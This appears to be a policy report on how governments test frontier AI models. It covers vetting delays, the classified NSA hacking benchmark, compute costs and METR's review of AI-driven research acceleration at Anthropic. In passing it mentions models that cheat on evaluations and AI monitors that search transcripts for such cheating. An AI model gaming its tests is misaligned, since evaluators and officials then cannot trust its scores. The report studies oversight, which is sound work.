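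Clearances are necessary when a test draws on classified knowledge. A weapons designer checks a model's answer about a nuclear warhead against secret designs, and an outsider would learn something about those designs just from seeing the answer marked "correct". The hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is also classified.

| Material | Permission needed | Place needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report and transcripts | Nondisclosure agreement | Secure office systems |
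| Unreleased model, unclassified test | Nondisclosure agreement | Isolated test network or the company's own service |
| Classified benchmark or weapons data | Clearance at the right level | Approved classified facility |

Much of the American centre's work falls in the first two rows, because its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. For the third, it can turn to the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings in specialists from the NSA, the departments of Defense and Energy, and other agencies. The taskforce had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Many of those specialists presumably hold clearances already, though they also have other jobs.

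### How long vetting takes

An American applying for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and, for Top Secret clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance.

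The most favourable official figures cover only the investigation. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, investigations averaged 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform. These averages are well below earlier peaks of 157 and 68 days, but they leave out the slowest 10% of cases. If those took 300 days each, the average for high-risk cases would be 84 days (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 300).

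The whole process takes much longer. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's guide by Jones, quotes an official government-wide figure of 205 days for a Top Secret clearance in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. For a Secret clearance in the same quarter, Jones found 104 days in one official report and 92 in a later one, which didn't explain the change. Contractors' employees wait longest for a Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports 243 days for them, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, so faster investigations alone won't help them much. The backlog of pending investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000.

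British vetting has three common levels. The lightest is the Counter Terrorist Check. The Security Check, which is enough for regular access to secret material, covers criminal, credit and security service records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to top secret material, adds a long interview and a closer look at the applicant's finances. The NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* that the vetting service aimed to finish 85% of the two lighter checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In April 2022 it finished only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days.

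Performance has since recovered. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in November 2025 that the service was meeting all its targets (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). He repeated this in April 2026 but gave no times, because the government doesn't disclose detailed performance data (Cabinet Office, *Defence*, 2026). Departments can ask for faster handling of up to 3% of their requests, so a department that submits 500 a year could have 15 handled faster.

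| Clearance | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Whole process, government-wide | 92 or 104 days |
| US Secret | Whole process, contractors | 197 days |
| US Top Secret | Whole process, government-wide | 205 days |
| US Top Secret | Whole process, contractors | 243 days |
| UK Security Check | Target for 85% of cases | 25 days |
| UK Developed Vetting | Target for 85% of cases | 95 days |

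None of the American clearance times fits inside a 30-day test window. If an agency started vetting a contractor for Top Secret clearance on the day a developer handed over its model, the decision would come about seven months after the window closed. A British agency might complete a Security Check within the window, but the evaluator would have less than a week left to test the model.

Vetting causes less delay for people who already have a clearance. Moving a vetted worker to a new post at the same level takes about two days within the Defense Department. About 80% of newcomers to the federal government, based on incomplete data, start work on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues. But starting work doesn't by itself give access to classified files, which is a problem for agencies that rely on short stays. Someone who starts a one-year term 45 days after applying,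 and gets a Top Secret clearance 205 days after applying, spends 160 days, or 44% of the term, without it.

An agency can avoid most of these delays by vetting people before it needs them. If it wants ten cleared hacking specialists at all times and each stays two years, it has to replace five a year. With vetting taking 205 days per person, about three applicants would be in the queue at a time. That is a modest administrative burden, provided the agency starts early enough.

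### The classified benchmark in practice

The NSA's benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models are classified. The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August is not, but only companies in the process will see its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. When Axios published the article, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" with early access. AISI's officials may therefore not know how their American counterparts will judge the same model.

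A lawsuit has not ended the secrecy. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records disclosed very little. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

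It is also unclear how much testing has taken place. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models on the market and was in talks with leading developers. He didn't name any company or say whether one had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully running, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House had told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

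Joining the programme is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides on the label with a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases, but it also leaves the NSA a third of the time for the same tests.

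### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials were growing more worried at the time about models helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

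In May, the Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. The developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Because CAISI's reports are on hold, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or wasn't publicly credited.

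The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July. The published report contains market data from 17 July, so it came out more than a month after the halt. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of the risk that models pose in chemistry, under a partnership with the renamed centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Neither publication gives the government's findings on an American company's unreleased model, which someone checking a developer's claims would want.

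### The case for secrecy and the case against

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the benchmark's tasks were public, their answers could leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Publishing tasks built on undisclosed software flaws would reveal those flaws to attackers, and a public ranking of hacking ability would show criminals which model to steal or misuse. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to keep it secret. Senator Ted Budd, a critic of the halt to publication, accepted much of this in a letter that called the NSA's expertise critical and warned that adversaries could steal the technology (Budd, 2026).

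Budd nevertheless asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where governments publish criteria and keep records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine.

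The strongest argument against secrecy is that evaluators make mistakes they don't notice. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned this only because other evaluators had posted their transcripts. Each of OpenAI's faulty tasks had passed a review by three engineers. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of spotting a given flaw, three cleared reviewers would all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), while ten would all miss it 3% of the time. A classified test has few possible reviewers, and because vetting takes months, as the figures above show, more can't be added quickly when a problem appears.

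The NSA has used versions of Mythos to test the defences of military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Few evaluators have such first-hand knowledge of what these models can do. But an agency that wants strong hacking tools may judge the danger of releasing such a model differently from an agency that only defends networks.

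The case for secrecy is strong for the tasks, fairly strong for the threshold and weak for the framework, since an attacker would learn little from rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that withholding the framework also puts open-source developers at a disadvantage, because most of them haven't read the rules and the large companies have.

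### Research centres as outside assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, which would provide an outside check without making the benchmark public. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have secure facilities, technical staff and existing Defense Department contracts, so the plan avoids most of the vetting delay. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the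 final decision.

The Federation concedes that another layer of review takes time and resources, but considers the burden manageable. The time needed depends on what the centres check. They can audit the benchmark for broken tasks and bad graders before any model arrives, which uses none of the 30 days. If they also review each model, a 10-day assessment would leave the NSA 20 days for everything else. Auditing the benchmark probably catches most of the errors that matter, since a faulty task distorts every model's score, but it wouldn't catch a model that cheats in a new way.

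Funding is less certain, as the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for work such as the benchmark. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, funds the centres, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the government. They might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its test is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate proposal for a new centre at the Commerce Department, argues that such centres can give objective analysis and respond quickly because they are independent. Commerce could sponsor such a centre to audit the NSA's work, which would at least separate the assessor's funding from the agency it was assessing.

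### Where the model runs

An agency can use an unreleased model through the company's own service, sending tasks to the company's computers, where the model stays. Or the company can install a copy inside a government system. Defense One lists both among the arrangements that the NSA's "access" might mean.

Using the company's service is quicker to set up and keeps the model's weights, the parameters that make it work, with the company. But it also sends the tasks to the company's machines, where staff could in principle read them, so it doesn't suit a classified benchmark unless the company has its own approved facility. Installing a copy in a classified system solves this problem, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

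Hosting also determines who can end a test. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls, even though the NSA had done nothing wrong and its clearances and facilities were in order. A copy on a government system would have been harder to withdraw, although the company or the Commerce Department might still have demanded that the agency stop using it.

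A government's own supercomputers are of limited help in testing a closed model that runs only on its developer's servers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, but it can't move such a model to a British supercomputer. AISI can use its machines to run the simulated networks that the model attacks and the AI monitors that search transcripts for cheating. It can also run open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which an agency can do without anyone's permission.

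### What a rerun costs

At the 50-million-token cap in AISI's March 2026 study, the average hacking run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Rerunning 100 tasks ten times each would therefore cost

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000,

and the ceiling, if every run cost $60, would be $60,000. Comparing the new model with the old one doubles these figures to $20,000 and $120,000. The earlier staffing calculation put ten people on a replication for four weeks, and their time costs about $292,000. The tokens for an average comparison would add only 7% to that.

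IFP's costing adds 8% for compute on top of staff and overheads, which makes compute a little under 7% of the total. On that basis, the American centre's $10 million budget includes about $680,000 for compute, enough for 34 such comparisons a year at the average price. But AISI notes that some leading evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At the same price per token, a run of 400 million tokens would cost eight times as much as a run of 50 million, or about $80,000 for 1,000 runs. If each doubling adds 5 points, the extra $70,000 would raise measured success by 15 points, which might well decide whether a model is above a threshold.

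Irregular, AISI's partner in the study, suggests a different measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A $10 run that works one time in twenty costs $200 per success. Officials can use this figure to estimate what an attack of that kind would cost someone who kept trying. Evaluators can also use it to choose a token budget, by setting the cap near the point where the cost per success is lowest. That cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong failed attempts.

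The length of a test depends on how many attempts the developer lets the agency run at once. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 attempts that take eight hours each. It finishes in a little over three days with 100 attempts running in parallel, but takes 33 days with 10, which is longer than the whole window under the executive order. The cost is the same either way, and the developer can raise the usage limit in minutes.

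For a hacking benchmark, access is usually the main constraint, and it also determines how long the test takes. Cost matters mainly for the longest tests and for a small agency that runs many of them. For this kind of result, the claim that agencies need the developer's cooperation is therefore strong, and the claim that they lack enough compute is weak. Tests with human participants are different because better access doesn't make a volunteer's laboratory task go faster.

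### Cutting the number of runs

Evaluators can also get more out of limited access by running fewer samples. Optstop, the AISI tool that ends sampling early, works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. As results come in, it calculates a credible interval, the range in which the AI model's true performance probably lies, for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It uses a statistical model that pools information across tasks but lets their difficulty differ. Sampling stops early if the interval narrows enough or settles. Otherwise, the test runs to its full planned length.

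A simplified calculation shows where the savings come from. If a model solves a task in 10 out of 10 attempts, and nothing was known beforehand about its success rate, the 95% credible interval runs from about 72% to nearly 100%. If it solves a task in 5 out of 10, the interval is almost twice as wide, from about 23% to 77%. An adaptive plan can stop early on the first task and use the saved runs on the second, whereas a fixed plan gives both the same number of attempts.

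A 57% saving, the smallest in AISI's trials, would cut the 1,000-run test to 430 runs and its cost from $10,000 to $4,300. The time saved matters more, because with 10 runs in parallel the test would take about 14 days instead of 33. AISI warns that the saving may be smaller if the original plan was already lean, and ten attempts per task is fairly lean.

Cautious agencies can first apply optstop to a finished test to see whether stopping early would have changed the answer. They can then use its "shadow mode", which runs the full test and reports how much stopping early would have saved. The tool records the reason for every stop so that a second analyst can check it. The tasks must be in random order, so that a run of easy ones at the start doesn't bias the estimate.

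It helps least when success is rare. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one success. At $10 each, the attempts would cost only $3,000, but running them ten at a time, for eight hours each, would take ten of the 30 days for that one task.

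## Relying on the developer's own interpretation

An agency with cleared staff, access to the model and enough tokens can still end up repeating the developer's view of a result. How much it does so depends on who produced the data, who chose the tests, who analysed the results and who drew the conclusion. An agency can rely on the developer for some of these steps and do the others itself, as in the invented hacking example.

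| Part of the judgement | If the agency relies on the developer | If the agency does it itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data | It uses the company's logs | It runs the models |
| Choice of tests | It accepts the company's 100 tasks as a measure of hacking ability | It adds its own tasks, or asks for results the company left out |
| Analysis | It takes 40 and 64 as the scores | It evens out the token budgets and removes the successes that came from a leftover file |
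| Conclusion | It accepts that the model is safe to release | It decides by its own criteria |

The analyst who had only the company's logs reached her own conclusion from them, showing that the fair gap was between 0 and 18 points, not 24. An agency could collect its own data and still rely on the company's interpretation. It could run the model on the company's tasks, with the company's scaffold, get 64 again and agree that there has been a jump. The company would then have made almost all the choices that determine what that score means.

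Independent analysis can't recover data that the developer leaves out, so an agency that works from logs needs a way to find out which logs exist.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The clearest real case concerns a result that outsiders could hardly have measured themselves. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, the non-profit evaluator, to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with 10 for a re-analysis and 40 for a replication in the earlier staffing calculation.

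METR takes no payment for such work, but it accepts access and free tokens from the companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the amount of compute it used in each kind of training. It also shared its analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts of a future model's results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR therefore relied on Anthropic for all internal data and most of the tests, but did its own analysis and drew its own conclusion.

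Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden advance, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. METR put the unreleased models on the same timeline, dating each by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. With their scores included, a lasting change of pace looked more plausible than a single jump.

### How METR arrived at "about twice"

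The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

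Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The estimate is the new rate of progress divided by the old one, so it depends on both. For example, if an index now rises by 19 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if it used to rise by 10, but only 1.4 if it used to rise by 13.5. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was. METR also considered whether Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

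Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result, so the estimate may not apply to open-ended research. The conclusion also rested on internal evidence that METR could not publish.

METR then had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that AI let staff try many ideas they would once have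 skipped, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But the figures of 12 times and twice could both be right, because they measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the reasoning, separating progress into growth in training compute and improvement in methods. Ajeya Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

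If compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate would take nine times as much labour.

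Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of improvement takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour as before, and perhaps 10 times after several months, because new ideas get harder to find. Her figures depend on assumed shares that nobody outside the company can check. But an official who read only the poll and took it to mean that models were improving 12 times faster would have overstated the change about sixfold.

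### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the missing material includes forecasts for future models.

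The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of which training methods worked could help a rival. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

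METR drew its own conclusion, but most of its readers can't. An official who has only the public version depends on METR for the analysis and the conclusion, much as METR depended on Anthropic for the data. The official can see that different choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, but can't see the evidence that led METR to settle on about 2.

### A reader with only the August report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company reaches it when it observes, or expects to observe, its models improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

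A government official who had read only that report would probably have concluded that the threshold was some way off. The words "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.5 times as fast or almost twice as fast. The private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

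The difference matters because nobody could measure the factor precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the uncertainty was about as wide as the interval METR later calculated for the AECI, and the estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, the true factor had a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but an official would still want to know about it.

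In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Anthropic's public summary of the evidence made this close judgement look clear. The official could have learned most of this by asking Anthropic for the central estimate and its range, if the company had answered.

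Anthropic revised its position quickly that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US securities law required it to describe risks to investors. On 2 November it wrote in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace, rather than on the performance of its current models.

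The previous day, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's forecast for its research as a whole. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to be. Outsiders could have checked an observed doubling against past scores, but to check an expected one they would need the company's forecasts, which METR had seen but could not publish.

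If METR's more worrying possibility was correct, Anthropic crossed the threshold at least 118 days before it said so. At twice the old pace, AI development would make about eight months' worth of its former progress in that time. Anthropic's plans for after the threshold is crossed include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems, so a late determination could delay safeguards as well as information.

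### What counts as a speed-up

Companies can mean different things by a speed-up, and one company can mean different things at different times, so an official may not be able to check one company's account against another's.

Suppose a developer reports no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and a few weeks later its chief executive tells an interviewer that AI has been a major factor in its recent gains.

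The two accounts may both be true, though they appear to conflict. Suppose the company's index of capability used to rise by 10 points a year, all from work that people led. As easy ideas run out, people contribute only 6 points a year, and AI contributes the other 4. The company could truthfully report no speed-up, since the index still rises by 10 points a year, and its chief could truthfully call AI a major factor, since it supplies 40% of the gains. AI could also have shortened the time between releases without increasing the progress made in a year.

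Anthropic's policy would give two more answers for the same company. The speed-up is a factor of 1 when the current pace is compared with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and 10/6, or about 1.7, when it is compared with the pace the company would expect without AI. An official who receives "no significant speed-up" from one developer and "about twice as fast" from another therefore can't tell whether the companies differ or just use different baselines.

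### What the developer knows, and what it wants

The best reason to rely on developers is that they know things an outsider can't easily learn. The people who trained a model know which runs failed, which tests they abandoned as faulty, and whether an odd score came from a new training method or a broken grader. METR had Anthropic's researchers explain what the internal numbers meant. Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up was also close to METR's, which suggests that the company's analysts were competent and fairly candid in writing.

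However, the developer has an interest in the answer. Crossing a threshold can bring new safeguards, delay and public alarm, so a developer may prefer a result just below the threshold. But a company about to sell shares may also want investors to hear that its research is getting faster, and securities law penalises it for hiding a serious risk. An official can't simply assume that a developer's figures are too low and adjust them upwards, because the developer may have reasons to understate or overstate them, depending on the audience.

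A developer can give a misleading picture without saying anything false. If its staff can defend any figure between 1.1 and 2.9, they can defend either "less than 2" or "more than 2", and they choose which analysis goes in the summary. Just as an agency can ask a company how many tests it ran, it can ask for every reasonable version of the analysis instead of only the one the company prefers.

Sometimes the published evidence is weak as well as selective. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey about model use, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the survey was of little use as evidence of overall risk, partly because of its small sample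 and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic invited METR in three months after that review. So criticism didn't cost the evaluator its access, at least in this case.

### Bank supervision under Basel II

Bank supervisors have long dealt with companies that measure their own risk. In 2004 an international committee of supervisors published Basel II, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. A large bank could use its own models to calculate part of that amount if its national supervisor approved them. For each loan, the bank estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

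For a $100 million loan to a company, the formula requires about $7.4 million of capital if the bank estimates a 1% chance of default, and about $5.6 million if it estimates 0.5%. These figures use the rules' usual assumptions that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan has two and a half years to run. Halving its estimate would therefore reduce the bank's required capital by about a quarter.

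A supervisor could approve the method and audit the data and still have no good way of telling which estimate was right. A bank with 200 such loans should see about two defaults a year if the true rate is 1%, and one if it is 0.5%. Even at 1%, if defaults were independent, the bank would have no more than one default in about 40% of years.

In 2013 the Basel Committee reported that 32 banks had given quite different risk estimates for the same set of governments, banks and companies. Differences between their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as 2 percentage points either way, though most banks were within 1 point. The economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig later found from German loan data that banks using their own models systematically under-reported risk, more so when they had more to gain.

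The precedent fits AI in one important respect, which is that the company produces the number that affects how strictly the government treats it and also holds most of the data and expertise. The fit is worse on two other points:

- Bank supervisors can demand records and refuse to approve a model, in which case the bank has to use a standard formula. Agencies that receive AI results through voluntary arrangements have no comparable power.
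- Banks' forecasts come true or fail regularly. If a trading model says that losses will exceed a certain amount on 1% of days, a year of about 250 trading days should contain two or three such days, and Basel's rules penalise a bank that has five or more. Nobody has a similar record for catastrophes caused by AI, and nobody wants one.

AI developers do make some forecasts that an agency could check. Anthropic predicts how future models will score, and those predictions prove right or wrong within months. If an agency received such predictions in confidence before each model was ready, it could learn whether a company tends to underestimate scores, without waiting for harm.

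Another possible remedy is a floor like the one the committee added to the international standard in 2017, which stops a bank's own models from bringing its total risk figure below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. An AI agency could likewise keep one simple test of its own and refuse to treat a model as much less dangerous than that test indicates. The test might well be crude, but the developer wouldn't control it.

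### When the agency can't insist

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, a log or a forecast. It can ask, and companies have given it a lot, but the developer decides how much access to give. In its study of cheating, for instance, AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models. So however skilled AISI's staff are, its dependence on developers for data is partly the developers' choice.

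The effect on AISI's conclusions is harder to judge. AISI is free to disagree with a developer, but officials who expect to need access to the developer's next model may soften the wording of their findings, and outsiders would not know. A legal power to require access would help, although a company that hands over only what the law requires can be less useful than one that volunteers an explanation.

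AISI could get part of the benefit by contract. METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose that the company had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An agency with the same right could tell a minister which data the company had withheld and how much the judgement would change if the missing results were bad. This would give the company a reason to answer the agency's questions without forcing anyone to publish a secret.

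### Private auditors and the official who reads the audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent private auditors verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information, as accountants check a company's books. They argue, among other things, that society would then not have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Some of the co-authors work at organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both relevant experience and a stake in the proposal.

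METR's assessment is good evidence for their case. A small non-profit team saw internal metrics, compute figures and forecasts, while AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, doesn't receive information about how companies train their leading models. Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several outside organisations, giving them access comparable to its own risk teams', according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

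Private auditors have their own problems with independence, because a company that pays for its audit can shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Their scheme has four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them, while those at the highest level could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and say the top two aren't yet feasible, so for now a private auditor would depend on the developer's data much as a government agency does.

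METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic was progressing, but it had no authority to decide how a government should respond, so hiring auditors still leaves that decision to the government. On 6 November Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while the company had said in its latest filing only that it might soon do so. An official who didn't understand why the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 with a different set of models would have to pick whichever account sounded more convincing, and could end up depending on the auditor instead of the developer.

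Understanding an audit takes far less work than doing one. The earlier staffing calculation allowed two people one week to read a developer's report, and reading an audit might take about the same. METR's audit took 28 person-weeks. Finishing that work within 30 days would take about seven people, even if interviews and data requests could go that fast.

The official would also need more information than the public has. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could give regulators the unredacted report in some cases. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. With that report, two competent officials could check whether the redacted evidence supports a factor of 2 or whether METR's team could as easily have settled on 1.4.

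## How quickly governments have judged new models so far

Two officials could read a full audit in about a week, but somebody has to send it to them first, and by then the developer may have known the result for months. It helps to time three waits separately:

- The notice clock runs from the developer's result until a government hears about it.
- The access clock runs from that day until the agency has the model or the data it needs.
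- The judgement clock runs from access until the agency has a finding that someone can act on.

Suppose the developer in the invented hacking example scores its new model on 1 March, tells the agency on 15 March and hands over the model on 20 March, and the agency finishes its reruns on 10 April. The three intervals are 14, 5 and 21 days, or 40 in all. If the company releases the model on 15 April, the official has five days to act. Doubling the agency's staff might cut the 21 days to 11, but it would not shorten the other 19, which depend mostly on the developer.

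### The dated cases

Public documents give at least some dates for eight real cases, though none of them gives all three clocks.

| Case | Notice clock | Access clock | Judgement clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, joint UK and US test, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; report out on 19 November |
| OpenAI's o1, joint UK and US test, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; report out on 18 December |
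| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Less than a week of access |
| Claude Mythos Preview, AISI, 2026 | Unknown; Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February | Unknown | Unknown; report out by 14 April |
| Claude Mythos Preview, CISA, 2026 | Unknown; briefing by 21 April at the latest | At least seven weeks | No public finding |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, 2026 | Unknown | None, since anyone can download it | A month at most; report out on 1 May |
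| GLM-5.2, CAISI, 2026 | Unknown | None, since anyone can download it | 22 days; report out nine days later |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AISI, 2026 | Unknown | No access before release | No finding before release |

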